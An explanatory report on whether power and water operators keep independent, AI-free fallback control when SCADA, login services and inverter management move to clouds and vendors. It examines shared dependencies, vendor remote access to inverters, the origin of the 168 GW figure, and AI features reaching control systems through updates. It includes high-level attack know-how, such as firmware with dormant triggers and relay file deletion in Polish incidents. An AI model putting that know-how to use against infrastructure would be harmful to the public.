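# Cloud-hosted and vendor-managed industrial control: do operators keep an independent fallback?

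## How are power grids and plants controlled, and what makes a control path independent?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the breakers in a power grid, the pumps in a water works or the presses in a factory. Operators used to keep most of it on their own premises, with few outside connections. Some now rent cloud servers for part of this monitoring and control. Equipment makers also monitor and update their products from their own servers, an arrangement called a vendor cloud, and some of those products now contain artificial intelligence. How much this matters depends on whether an operator can keep running by other means, or at least shut down in an orderly way, when the outside service stops.

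### The layers of control

Most automatic control works as a loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as the pressure in a pipe. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction, which an actuator (such as a valve, motor or breaker) carries out. NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times for these loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes in its 2023 guide to OT security. People may not be able to keep up reliably with the faster loops, and a distant computer may respond too late, so the controller is often close to the equipment.

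Loops can also be stacked, so that one loop supplies the set point of the loop below it. Engineers describe the stack with the Purdue model, which numbers the levels from the machinery up to head office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the source of the version used here. It is voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from the US and other countries.

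Level 0 consists of field devices, meaning sensors and actuators. A breaker that loses its controller normally stays as it was, and a valve either stays where it is or moves to the position its spring pushes it to. If the device has a handle, someone can still work it by hand.

Level 1 holds the local controllers. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run machinery by fixed logic, and remote terminal units (RTUs) do a similar job at outlying sites and report to a control centre. A local controller can often run for a while without the levels above it, because it keeps its last set points and continues running its control loop. Protective relays, which trip a breaker when they detect a fault, work the same way. According to NIST, such devices in most cases have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre.

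Level 2 is local supervision. It includes the screens operators use to monitor and control a process, and supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which collects readings from equipment across many sites and sends commands back. Operators who lose level 3 can still run the process from their screens, but without the site-wide historian, which stores past readings, or the software that coordinates production. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. A plant that loses them can in principle keep producing, even if it cannot take orders or send bills.

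The layers are less cleanly separated in practice than in diagrams. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, 2026 guidance from the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, tells operators to check whether an outage in a business system could shut down an industrial process.

A controller working from old instructions is also useful only while they suit current conditions. Suppose a grid battery loses its link while discharging at 50 MW as instructed. It continues at 50 MW until it is empty, whatever the grid needs. NIST describes a worse case, in which a microwave network fails and a transmission operator loses monitoring and control. As a result, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a wide-area blackout. Local control can work without new instructions only for a limited time, which varies greatly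 from one process to another.

On the high-voltage grid the supervisory software goes by the name of energy management system (EMS). It gives the people in the control centre a picture of the grid and lets them operate devices remotely. Trouble with it is fairly common. A working group at NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the mandatory standards for that grid, analysed 521 EMS events that companies had reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. Planners take the extreme case seriously too. The North American Transmission Forum, or NATF, assessed a complete loss of EMS and SCADA across several regions for several days, while FERC and NERC (2017) studied what losing those systems would do to the work of restoring power. (FERC is the US federal energy regulator.)

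### Loss of view and loss of control

Operators suffer a loss of view when they can no longer see the state of their equipment, and a loss of control when they can no longer send it commands. The two often happen together, but a one-way data feed can keep working after the command channel fails.

MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020), an entry in the research organisation's catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, defines the term more narrowly, as a sustained or permanent loss that requires hands-on work at the equipment to fix. A separate entry, MITRE's *Denial of View*, covers a temporary loss, which ends when the interference ends. In MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020), operators cannot issue any commands even after the interference has subsided. The catalogue deals with attackers, but a cloud outage or a severed cable can leave a control room in much the same position. The plainer meanings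 above apply whether or not an attacker caused the loss.

The equipment may keep running through either loss. On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control devices at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost communication with the farms and could not control them remotely, but generation continued, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team. In an attack on a German steel mill, reported by the country's information security office in 2014, control components failed and the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace caused damage and unsafe conditions, according to MITRE. Unlike a blast furnace, a solar farm can run for a while without the control centre, so operators have to establish for each process whether it can do the same.

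Recovery can depend on manual work. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid shut operators out of their own equipment, crews restored much of the power by hand.

### Five questions about a control path

A control path is the whole chain of people, software, networks and devices through which a command reaches a piece of equipment. Many sites have several. Two paths are independent if they share no component or service whose loss would stop both. Such a component or service, called a shared dependency, is easy to overlook. In the typical layout that CERT Polska describes, a farm's substation had a primary and a backup link to the grid operator's SCADA. Both links served the same RTU, so the backup didn't help once attackers had wrecked it.

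NERC's *EOP-008-1*, a grid standard on losing a control centre, required primary and backup functions that "do not depend on each other" and a yearly test in which the backup ran for at least two continuous hours. Its successor, *EOP-008-2*, requires certified operators to staff the backup once control has moved there. These requirements name the organisations that run the grid (reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators) but not the operators of power plants.

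Five questions will bring most shared dependencies at a plant to light.

A control path's independence depends partly on whose computers it runs on. Two control rooms in different cities amount to one path if both use the same application in the same cloud data centre. The NCSC wants operators to ask whether any new connection makes the system reliant on external services, and so harder to isolate in an emergency.

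The independence of a control path depends partly on which network it crosses. Connections bought from two telecoms companies can still pass through the same router. MITRE recommends a backup channel that uses different systems and technologies from the main one, to minimise failures that affect both. Private networks need the same scrutiny as public ones. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the December campaign had hit a second heat and power plant, and that the attack involved a private APN, a closed section of a mobile network that keeps a customer's devices apart from the public internet.

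*Which login or licence service does it need?* Software on a server at the plant still depends on an outside service if it has to check passwords with a cloud login service or its licence with the vendor. Nobody may notice this dependency until a session expires during an outage. Passwords can also be a shared dependency. CERT Polska found that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several facilities, in which case one stolen login can give an attacker access to all of them.

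A backup's independence depends partly on who can change its software. A vendor that can send new firmware to both the main controller and its backup can disable both with one bad update, even if the vendor's servers play no part in daily operation. NCSC suggests that operators consider how far they can influence a supplier's security design and whether the contract gives them enforceable requirements on updates and access. CISA says contracts should specify when certain AI features can be turned on or off, and should leave control of them with the operator.

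An independent control path also needs someone on site who can operate it. A breaker handle is of little use if the only person who knows how to use it is four hours away. The NCSC advises that isolation plans should cover supplier contracts, including what happens when a site visit has to replace remote support. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage.

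Whether a control path is independent depends on the kind of failure. A duplicate server may protect against a dead power supply but not against an intruder with the administrator's password, so NIST cautions that the redundancy built into SCADA systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

### Three paths into a 200 MW plant

As an example, a fictional 200 MW plant has solar panels and batteries on one site. Inverters convert the direct current from both into alternating current for the grid. A substation at the edge of the site raises the voltage, and its main breaker connects the plant to the grid. Nobody works there permanently. CERT Polska describes such substations as typically unmanned and remotely managed.

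The everyday control path begins in the plant operator's control centre. The centre's SCADA system runs in a commercial cloud on virtual machines, software-defined computers that share physical hardware. A dispatcher signs in through a cloud login service and orders the plant to reduce its output to 120 MW. The order crosses the internet, passes through the site's router and reaches a plant controller, which divides the 120 MW among the inverters. If the cloud fails, the plant controller keeps following the last order it received, and the dispatcher can no longer see or control the plant.

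Another path runs through the inverter manufacturer's cloud. The inverters send performance data to the manufacturer and receive firmware updates over the same connection. At this plant, the manufacturer can also use it to change settings and stop the inverters, so it is a control path even if the operator thinks of it as a maintenance service. It might serve as a fallback if the manufacturer's staff agreed to cut the plant's output while the operator's cloud was down.

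The remaining path is the switchgear in the substation. Relays trip the main breaker when they detect a fault, and a technician on site can open it by hand. The grid operator may also be able to open it remotely through an RTU, but that relies on a network. Opening the breaker disconnects the plant from the grid but can't set its output to 120 MW, so operators can use this path to stop safely but not to keep operating.

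| | Operator's cloud control centre | Inverter manufacturer's cloud | Switchgear on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose computers? | The cloud provider's, then the plant controller and inverters | The manufacturer's, then the inverters | The relays; none for hand operation |
| Which network? | Internet and site router | Internet and the same site router | None |
| Which login or licence? | Cloud login service, SCADA licence | Manufacturer's accounts | None, only keys to the substation |
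| Who can change the software? | Operator, SCADA supplier and cloud provider; manufacturer for the inverters | Manufacturer | Whoever services the relays |
| Who is present? | A dispatcher, far away | Support staff, far away | A technician, after the drive |

The two cloud paths belong to different companies, but they share the site router and both end in inverters whose firmware the manufacturer can change. A broken router disables both paths, and a bad update could too. A control path should include the firmware that receives an order and acts on it, but not the solar panels or breaker contacts being controlled. All paths end at that equipment, so if it counted, no two paths could ever be independent.

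The switchgear offers the most independent control path, but only under certain conditions. If the relay supplier can reach the relays through the site firewall, someone outside can alter them. In two cases in Poland, attackers deleted files that protection and control relays needed, and the relays shut down and would not restart. A technician could still operate a breaker after such an attack if it opens without the relay and the technician can get to it. An operator can test how independent the path is by disconnecting services one at a time and timing how long the remaining functions keep working.

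### What "AI-free" means

An AI-free fallback is a way to keep operating or stop safely without using a machine-learned model. Fixed logic, relays and manual switching all qualify.

The term "AI" needs defining because its meaning can be very broad. CISA uses a definition from US law that covers systems making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Under that definition, its guidance counts ladder logic (the rule-by-rule programming common in PLCs) and a class of safety systems as AI that involves no machine learning. A ban on all AI in this sense would rule out much of the equipment an operator would want to fall back on. The guidance focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents (software that uses such models to act on its own) because these pose harder safety and security problems in OT.

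The dividing line is therefore whether a system's behaviour comes from rules an engineer wrote and can read back, as in a ladder-logic program, or from training data, as in a machine-learned model. Statistical models are a grey area, but CISA treats traditional statistical modelling, such as a regression that forecasts demand, as separate from machine learning, and on that reading it can stay in the fallback.

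A controller's location doesn't show whether it uses AI, since some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models. CISA advises operators to have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Returning to traditional automation is possible only if it is still in place and working.

Whether a control path uses AI is a separate question from whether it is independent. A fixed timetable sent to the example plant from the inverter manufacturer's cloud involves no learned model, but it stops arriving when the internet connection fails. A learned model that schedules the batteries from a computer on site could keep working through the same outage. The main breaker, operated by a technician standing beside it, is both AI-free and independent, but it can only disconnect the plant.

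## Which control functions have moved to clouds and remote vendors?

The operator of the example plant runs its SCADA system on a rented cloud, and the inverter manufacturer has separate remote access. Real operators combine outside services in many ways. Some send out only sensor readings, while others depend on a company that could switch off their equipment without asking them. The table lists five arrangements, starting with the one that moves the least control off the site.

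| Arrangement | What runs off site | Who can send a command through it |
|---|---|---|
| Data copied out for analysis | Storage, charts and fault detection | Nobody, if the link carries only outgoing data |
| Security and login services | Password checks, malware protection, software updates | Nobody directly, but administrators decide who can log in |
| Cloud-hosted SCADA | The operator's screens and command software | The operator's staff, and anyone who takes over the cloud accounts |
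| Contractor's control room | Screens, software and dispatchers | The contractor's staff |
| Manufacturer's cloud | Device management and firmware updates | The manufacturer, sometimes with nobody else involved |

A single site can use several of these at once.

### Why operators move

Some operators choose a cloud service, while others find that their suppliers have moved to the cloud without their input. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* (Folkerth, 2026) mostly describes the second situation. Lew Folkerth works for ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance with NERC's standards, and is on the team drafting NERC's rules for cloud services. His slides, from a March 2026 workshop, give his own opinions and not the team's.

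Software vendors, he says, are moving their products to the cloud, including tools for managing work and monitoring networks. Security software is moving too. On-premises versions of endpoint detection and response (EDR), which monitors individual computers for signs of an intruder, are becoming less capable and more expensive than cloud versions. Some suppliers also offer cloud-based multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and staff may prefer it to carrying a physical token. Some small generation companies already run their control centres in a cloud.

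Folkerth bases the claim about EDR on his experience, which includes five years auditing companies against NERC's cyber security (CIP) standards, and gives no prices or test results. If he is right, an operator who wants to keep everything on site will pay more each year for weaker protection, and may eventually find no on-site product to buy.

Cost and convenience matter too. *SCADA as a Service*, an undated paper by the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, names water and wastewater in Australia and New Zealand as the most obvious market, because internet connections in remote areas there have improved and councils want to save their ratepayers money. Masson (2020), in *Protecting Industrial Control Systems in the Cloud*, writes that industrial control in the cloud had been possible in theory for at least ten years but that the risks had kept uptake slow. The pandemic then made it harder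 to manage systems on site. Both sources have a commercial interest, since Yokogawa sells the service and Masson's employer, Darktrace, sells security for it. But the NCSC also said, according to ITPro's *SCADA is heading to the cloud*, that many OT organisations were now looking to the cloud after years in which the idea was commonly dismissed.

These accounts give no quantities more precise than "many" and "some". Folkerth also quotes the CIP Roadmap, a plan that NERC published in January 2026, on where cloud systems for grid operations are growing: data analysis, AI, security tools, distribution grids and the control systems of inverter-based plants. The passage gives no percentages, so it supports the claim that cloud use is growing but doesn't show how widespread it is.

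### Copies of data

An operator can send readings to a cloud service without moving its control system there. Severn Trent Water's *Condition Monitoring* (2025), a contract award notice of 22 August, describes a framework for doing this at Severn Trent, which serves the English Midlands, and at Hafren Dyfrdwy in Wales. The framework covers sensors, their installation, and cloud-based software that analyses and displays their readings. The sensors pick up vibration and electrical signals, which can change as a pump or motor wears out. If the cloud service fails, the pumps keep running, but engineers lose their early warnings.

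The link may still be able to carry traffic both ways. An operator who wants to rule out incoming commands can fit a data diode, whose hardware passes data in only one direction. With an ordinary firewall, somebody can let commands in by changing the rules. Under NCSC guidance, operators should document a formal business case before designing any connection to their OT, which at least leaves a record of the link's purpose.

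Some hosted data has little to do with control. Siemens hosts a software service that collects smart-meter readings every 15 minutes for Northumbrian Water, a utility serving 4.5 million people. The readings help find leaks, but losing them for a day wouldn't stop a treatment works.

An analysis service becomes a control service once its results go back to the equipment without a person in between. For a planned 2025 trial on its sewers, Severn Trent Water wanted software that would use forecasts both to recommend control actions and to update set points automatically. The company did not specify in its requirements whether the software would run in a cloud or on its own computers. If it runs in a cloud, a data feed that began as an aid to engineers becomes part of the control path.

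### Security and login services

Bridewell's *Water Company Achieve Cloud-Based OT Transformation with Azure* describes how the security company moved a UK water company's login service, and much else, to the cloud. The login service controls who can open valves, though it doesn't open them itself. Bridewell is describing its own work and gives neither the client's name nor a date, so the account is useful mainly for the design.

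Before the two-year project, the company's industrial sites had no remote network connection. Staff monitored them through a dial-up telemetry system, and leased lines connected some of the treatment works. The company wanted remote support, equipment performance monitoring, and a replacement for the leased lines. Bridewell built a data centre in Microsoft's Azure cloud and linked the sites to it over a private network.

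Logins for the entire OT estate now go through that data centre, as do software updates, backups, malware protection and the management of the sites' security appliances. To work on a site remotely, engineers start a temporary virtual machine in Azure and connect through it for a limited time. The people who can send commands are therefore the company's own engineers and anyone else the Azure administrators grant access.

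Bridewell put read-only domain controllers at remote sites in case the link to Azure failed. These local copies of the account directory can check logins but can't change accounts. Staff can still sign in without Azure if the local copy holds their credentials, which removes the most obvious shared dependency from the design.

The copies help less against an intruder, because they get their contents from the central directory. If someone alters accounts in Azure, the changes spread to the sites through normal operation. Bridewell acknowledges that the new connections would make any breach worse, since an attacker could reach several systems at once. The old sites were awkward to run, but problems had fewer ways to spread between them.

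Cloud-based EDR raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Many of these products let security staff cut a suspect computer off from the network. If that computer runs an operator's screens, staff who may never have seen the plant can cause a loss of view by isolating it.

### Cloud-hosted SCADA

In March 2024 the NCSC published guidance for organisations considering moving SCADA itself to the cloud. Industrial Cyber's *UK's NCSC guides migrating SCADA systems to cloud for OT organizations* describes the forms this move can take. In a full migration, the cloud handles both control and telemetry (readings from remote equipment). A hybrid without cloud control sends telemetry to the cloud for analysis, while an on-site SCADA system still issues commands. A hybrid with cloud control puts some of the system's functions, or some of its backup arrangements, in the cloud. An operator can also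 keep SCADA on site and hold a cold standby in the cloud, a copy that staff start only when the main system fails.

An outage at the cloud provider would affect the four arrangements very differently. After a full migration, dispatchers would lose both view and control. In a hybrid without cloud control, they would lose some analysis. With a cold standby in the cloud, they might not notice the outage unless the on-site system failed at the same time. Because the cloud is the fallback in that arrangement, the operator also has to check whether it shares dependencies with the on-site system.

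According to Industrial Cyber, the NCSC says operators have to consider how they would recover critical functions if the cloud or the connection to it failed, including "break-glass" (emergency) procedures for regaining local control. A cold standby needs periodic tests and scripts that can build its servers and critical connections automatically, so that staff don't have to do this by hand during an incident. Operators of essential services must also consider their duties under the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018.

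The NCSC says an operator should know who owns the cloud environment and who holds its root administrator account, which can change or delete everything in it. If a managed service provider owns the accounts, a break-in at the provider is much more likely to affect its customers, and one provider may serve several critical companies. The operator should also consider whether it has the people and policies for the change and whether its technology suits a cloud. Where possible, it should avoid "lift and shift", which means copying an existing system to rented servers without redesigning it. The staff who operate the SCADA system should have a say in the design.

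The move calls for caution because designers of older SCADA systems expected them to be cut off from the internet and from the company's office network. A cloud-hosted system is connected to the internet from the start, so the operator has to recreate that separation with access controls and monitoring. Older field equipment makes this harder because it often needs its own local accounts, which leaves the operator with many passwords to store and protect.

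Even so, the guidance "does not aim to dictate that cloud is the right (or wrong) approach", according to one of the agency's security architects, quoted in DIGIT. He wanted each organisation to decide based on its own risks and technical needs. That is defensible for a regulator's adviser, since a reservoir and a blast furnace carry different risks, but it leaves the hard judgement with the operator. Whether cloud hosting makes control safer overall is discussed later.

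Public evidence of real deployments is harder to interpret than the guidance. On 28 August, apparently in 2020, Tech Monitor reported that Severn Trent Water was inviting bids for a £4.8 million replacement for its SCADA systems. The company wanted to bring its data sources into "an integrated Azure hosted platform" for monitoring alarms, forecasting, and managing the operation and control of its assets. It is unclear from the wording whether staff would send commands from Azure or only monitor from there. The report also covers only the tender, not what the company eventually built.

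That October, Masson wrote that a major UK water company, which he did not name, had announced plans the month before to move a significant part of its SCADA system to the cloud. He called it one of the most high-profile moves of its kind. The company may have been Severn Trent, but this is a guess based on its tender, which is about the right date and size.

Newer notices can be just as unclear about hosting. Yorkshire Water's *Regional Telemetry System* (2025), an award notice of 2 December, covers a £24 million contract with Schneider Electric to replace the system through which the utility monitors about 6,500 devices in near real time and intervenes when needed. The contract is due to run for ten years and could be extended to the end of 2045. The present system handles more than 275,000 streams of data, from reservoir levels to the state of pumps and valves. Yorkshire Water does not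 state in the notice whether the new system will run on its own servers, in a cloud or on both, so anyone counting cloud SCADA systems from public contracts couldn't classify it.

In electricity, the clearest sign of full cloud control comes from Folkerth. The small companies in his slides operate generators from cloud-based control centres, and they keep growing. Some are now passing 1,500 MW, the threshold at which NERC's rules class a control centre as medium-impact and impose more requirements. Eight plants the size of the 200 MW example would exceed it. Folkerth does not name or count the companies, but his remark establishes that cloud control of generation has gone beyond pilot projects.

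### Control rooms run by contractors

In the arrangements described so far, the operator's own staff normally issue the commands, even if they use someone else's computers. An owner of wind farms, solar plants or batteries can also hire a contractor to run the control room. Because most of these sites are unstaffed, one control room can manage plants in several countries.

*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the industry association SolarPower Europe commissioned from the consultancy DNV, lists the parties that may have remote access to a solar plant. They include the owner, the inverter manufacturer, installers, grid companies, maintenance contractors and aggregators, which pool many small plants and manage them as one. DNV regards grid companies and larger aggregators as a fairly small risk because they already have to follow strict rules for critical infrastructure.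 Most of the others have limited rights over limited capacity, but DNV adds that a large installer or service provider may have access to enough capacity to threaten grid stability.

Suppose the contractor's centre fails on a windy night and the grid operator wants output cut by half within ten minutes. The owner would need a trained dispatcher, a current list of sites and a connection that doesn't pass through the contractor's network. An owner that gave up its own control room to save money may have none of these.

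Contractors also make the number of independent operators look larger than it is. Twenty separate owners could all rely on the same control room, and a register of plant owners wouldn't show it. Folkerth's slides don't make clear who staffs the cloud-based control centres he mentions, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

### Manufacturers' access to inverters

The inverter manufacturer can sometimes bypass the operator's SCADA system and the contractor's control room. Modern inverters usually have an internet connection and can take commands over it, according to the International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). The agency calls the inverter the "brain" of a solar, wind or battery installation. All of the world's almost 3 TW of solar capacity depends on inverters.

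DNV found that the manufacturer typically has full remote access to every inverter it has installed, so the SolarPower Europe report treats manufacturers as the highest risk. Someone with access to a manufacturer's management portal could change the operating mode of a whole fleet or alter its voltage and frequency settings. A firmware update could also contain instructions that lie dormant until a certain date or grid condition, then disable protections or shut the inverters down. Outside tests are unlikely to find such code before it runs.

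On most rooftops, the manufacturer can reach the inverter without involving the grid operator or anyone else, and rooftops held 65% of Europe's solar capacity in 2024. Large plants are more likely to have a firewall and someone who manages access. DNV expected new EU security rules to restrict manufacturers' access to large plants further, but noted that the rules do not explicitly require this and that the problem would probably persist at many plants.

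### Where the 168 GW comes from

The best-known figure for this kind of access comes from the European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC). In a press release of 30 April 2025, ESMC (2025) claimed that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, "already control remote access to 168 GW of PV capacity in Europe". ESMC cited page 40 of DNV's report.

That page has a chart of inverter shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023, based on data from the research firm Wood Mackenzie, but no measurement of remote access. Huawei accounts for 114 GW of the shipments and Sungrow for 54 GW, a total of 168 GW. ESMC describes this nine-year total as capacity the two companies can reach today.

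DNV more cautiously assumed that each manufacturer could reach 70% of its installed inverters or send them firmware updates, which would amount to about 118 GW for the two companies together. The installed base is also uncertain because, as DNV says, data on installed capacity by manufacturer is not readily available. Total shipments in the chart come to about 350 GW, yet the SolarPower Europe report puts Europe's total installed solar in 2024 at around 337 GW, which should include plants built before the period the chart covers. Some of the shipped inverters were probably in warehouses, had replaced broken ones, or had gone to countries not counted in the 337 GW.

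DNV reports that seven manufacturers each have access to more than 10 GW and 13 have access to more than 5 GW. Taking 70% of the shipments in its chart gives six and 12 instead. The published numbers fit if the leftover category "all others", at 18 GW, counts as a single manufacturer.

ESMC used the larger figure again in 2026, in proposed amendments to the EU's new Cybersecurity Act. It described the figure as capacity "installed in the Union", although DNV's chart covers shipments to Europe. ESMC also says that the European Commission's impact assessment for the act contains the claim. If so, the official case for the act includes a shipment total, even though no one has counted the connections.

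ESMC has a commercial interest in the matter because it represents Europe's solar manufacturers (PV Tech, *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China*), which compete with Huawei and Sungrow. Its amendments would stop new inverters from high-risk suppliers being connected to the EU grid. In the same paper, ESMC says that European and other Western manufacturers could meet all of the EU's demand and that much of their capacity is underused. Its press release also makes inconsistent comparisons, equating 200 GW of solar with more than 200 nuclear plants but 400 GW with the output of 150 to 200.

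The access is nonetheless real. The IEA, which doesn't sell inverters, also describes them as remotely controllable, and it puts China's share of global inverter manufacturing capacity at around 80% in 2025. Companies outside China have this access too. ESMC's secretary general, Christoph Podewils, told the German broadcaster DW that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch", which they normally use for safety or to stabilise the grid. The German manufacturer SMA shipped 30 GW to Europe over the same nine years. An operator worried about losing its inverters to a bad update or a failed server has as much reason to ask SMA what it can change remotely as to ask Huawei.

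A proper count would begin with inverters in service and record which are online, who can command them, and whether the owner can block those commands. The total could be well below 118 GW and still be large compared with the failures that grids normally plan for. In 2023 two French nuclear units tripped together and took 2.66 GW off the European grid, which kept running without automatically disconnecting customers. On DNV's assumption, Huawei's share alone is about 80 GW, thirty times as much. Solar panels rarely produce their full rating and produce nothing at night, so the capacity a manufacturer can reach overstates the power it could remove at any moment. DNV was less concerned about lost power than about inverters that stay connected and swing the grid's voltage up and down until other equipment trips to protect itself.

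## How does AI reach control systems through vendor updates?

A vendor that can send new firmware to a plant can also send new AI features, whether or not the operator asked for them. The operator's ability to refuse them depends largely on where the model runs. A model on a server at the plant changes only when someone installs something there, but the vendor can change a model on its own computers without involving anyone at the plant.

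The table separates four routes by what they leave the operator able to do.

| How the AI arrives | What can the operator see? | Test it first? | Refuse it? | Reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software update on site | New version, new files, sometimes a new server | Yes, on a spare system | Yes, but staying on an old release may mean missing later fixes | Yes, from a backup |
| New model on the vendor's servers | Different results, unless the vendor gives notice | Only if the vendor offers a trial | Only by leaving the service | Only the vendor can |
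| Device with built-in AI that needs the internet | The device and its network traffic | Yes, by unplugging it before purchase | Easily before purchase, with difficulty afterwards | By disabling the AI, if the device allows it, or replacing the device |
| Assistant or agent that writes logic or proposes commands | Each proposal, if someone reads it | Code, yes, in simulation; a live command, hardly | Yes, one proposal at a time | Code, yes; a command already carried out, perhaps not |

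### AI at each level of control

CISA's December 2025 guidance gives examples of AI for each level of the Purdue model. Field devices at level 0 mainly supply data for training models. At level 1, small models in local controllers balance loads, detect anomalies or help keep equipment in a known safe state. At level 2, models search SCADA data for early signs of a fault and alert operators. At level 3, models use the historian's records to predict when equipment will need maintenance, and may also recommend actions. On the business networks, AI agents and large language models (LLMs) help with office work, and other models look for unusual behaviour in OT and IT data.

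CISA describes predictive models as typical of levels 0 to 3 and LLMs as typical of the business levels. But Emerson already sells a generative AI assistant inside a control system for power and water plants, and Siemens sells an agent that writes code for level 1 controllers. A model's level is a poor guide to its influence, because an agent on an engineer's office computer can write code that controls a valve for years.

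### A new release on site

Emerson (2025) launched its Ovation Virtual Advisor on 15 July as part of release 4.0 of Ovation, its control system for power and water plants. Staff can ask it questions about the system in ordinary language. It also monitors the health of controllers, workstations and networks, and suggests steps for tracing a fault.

The advisor makes recommendations, and people issue the commands. According to Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*, it needs release 4.0 or later, a subscription and an AI server supplied by Emerson. The company says that the models run on this server, that operational data stays within the customer's security boundary and that the product doesn't depend on a public cloud. These are vendor claims, but a customer can test the claim about the public cloud by disconnecting the internet and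 checking whether the advisor still answers questions.

Emerson also claims that local AI "ensures deterministic behavior", but running a model on site doesn't guarantee that the same input always gives the same output, which is what "deterministic" normally means. CISA points out that engineers usually build some randomness into LLMs so that they don't always answer the same question in the same way. An operator could test this by asking the advisor one question twenty times and comparing the answers.

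The advisor can also change without a vendor update. Emerson's data sheet *Ovation Virtual Advisor* describes a password-protected function that lets customers add and annotate the data behind the answers. Anyone who tests the advisor therefore needs a record of what colleagues add afterward.

Refusing this product looks fairly easy. Sustainability Matters' *Emerson Ovation AI-enabled virtual advisor* reports that Emerson offers release 4.0 with the advisor for new systems and upgrades. The advisor has a separate server and subscription, which suggests that a customer could take the release without it. Emerson doesn't describe an off switch on the product page, but since the advisor issues no commands, shutting down its server should leave the controllers and the operators' screens working. An operator would be sensible to test this before relying on it.

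Switching AI off becomes harder once it is part of daily work. On 27 July, Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for Ovation 4.0, due that autumn, with another 28 planned. The five run continuously in the background. One diagnoses why a turbine's start-up sequence has stalled, and another summarises alarms when hundreds go off at once. The others predict equipment failures, trace the causes of trips and identify control loops that need retuning. The company says that in one early deployment an agent took seconds to find a fault that would previously have taken hours, but it doesn't name the plant.

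Emerson mostly describes these agents as making recommendations, but it also says they take action "with human approval". For those actions, that approval is the last check before the agent affects the equipment. A dispatcher who approves forty sound suggestions a week may not check the next one carefully. If the alarm agent fails, every alarm should still arrive, but someone who has read only summaries for two years will have to sort through hundreds of alarms unaided.

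Some updates contain no AI but let users add it. AVEVA, an industrial software company, is adding support for the programming languages C# and Python to its platform for operator screens and SCADA. IT Brief UK reports that this would let users run AI algorithms closer to their equipment. An operator searching the release notes for "AI" could easily miss an entry about Python. The operator's own engineers or a contractor could write such a model, and who can see, test and remove it depends on who wrote it. AVEVA also plans to support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software, in cloud and on-site systems.

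AVEVA's own assistant does less for now. According to slides from AVEVA (2026), it searches live readings, documents and help files in response to plain-language questions, and it can draw charts. The slides also list further functions planned for later releases, so an approval based on today's search tool may not cover next year's version.

An operator can usually reconstruct a change on site if it keeps good records. Emerson's *Ovation Curation Tool* describes software that provides version control and a detailed change history for production systems. Emerson licenses the software for one, three or five years at a time, so at least some customers have to pay extra for a full history of their own control system.

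### A model on the vendor's servers

A grid company needs forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output to decide which generators and batteries to use. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment and grid software, sells a machine-learning product, GridOS Forecasting, that produces these forecasts. It works with GE Vernova's software for controlling distribution grids and for managing small resources such as batteries. Like the sewer forecasts in Severn Trent's planned trial, its predictions become part of the control path if other software acts on them automatically.

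Industrial News' *Norway's One Grid Operation taps GE Vernova for grid orchestration software* describes a Norwegian operator's plan to run its distribution control software on its own premises and the other GridOS applications in Amazon's cloud. If the cloud failed, the operator should still be able to control the grid, but it could lose the software that manages wind power, batteries and electric vehicles. Local control would also suffer if the on-site software needs data from the cloud applications.

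GE Vernova's software can run on Amazon's servers without GE Vernova controlling the updates. If the utility holds the cloud account, it may be able to choose when a new model goes live, or to keep the old one. If the vendor runs the service for all its customers, the utility's forecasts may change without warning. An operator needs to know which arrangement it is buying, and it can't tell from a sales page that mentions only "the cloud".

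In June, GE Vernova (2026) published a white paper on autonomous operation at the edge of the grid, alongside new software for transmission companies. The paper indicates that the company expects a market for more automation, but it isn't evidence that any utility has handed over control.

AI already controls some home batteries. Release notes from around 2024 by Enphase, a US maker of inverters and batteries, introduce an "AI Optimization" profile for Californian customers, which is meant to increase their bill savings automatically. Homeowners choose the profile in an app and can switch to another called Self-Consumption, so they can turn the AI off and the battery will still work.

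The same Enphase notes list a fix for a fault that made systems hold back surplus solar power when they should have exported it. Another fault, which affected the Self-Consumption profile, stopped a battery's discharge window from being set. Enphase doesn't attribute either fault to AI. Ordinary software errors can have the same effect on a battery as a bad AI model, and a homeowner can't tell from a one-line note whether the company changed the app, the battery's firmware or something on its own servers.

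### Devices that need the internet

CISA warns that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. It gives the example of vendors building in models that predict how grid frequency behaves, and it expects more devices that can modify control. CISA doesn't name products or estimate how many devices need a connection.

A buyer may wrongly assume that the device runs locally because it is installed at the plant. If it loses its external connection, it might keep using its current model, switch to fixed logic or stop. The simplest way to find out which is to disconnect it during acceptance testing for longer than any login or licence is likely to last. An operator that discovers the dependency only after installing 300 devices can still block their traffic at the firewall, but may lose the function it paid for.

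Industrial AI doesn't always need a permanent connection. Siemens has announced a version of its assistant for machine operators that runs on local hardware, stores its data there and works without an internet connection. Emerson makes similar claims for its advisor. A vendor that insists on a permanent connection should therefore be able to explain why its product needs one.

### Software that writes control logic

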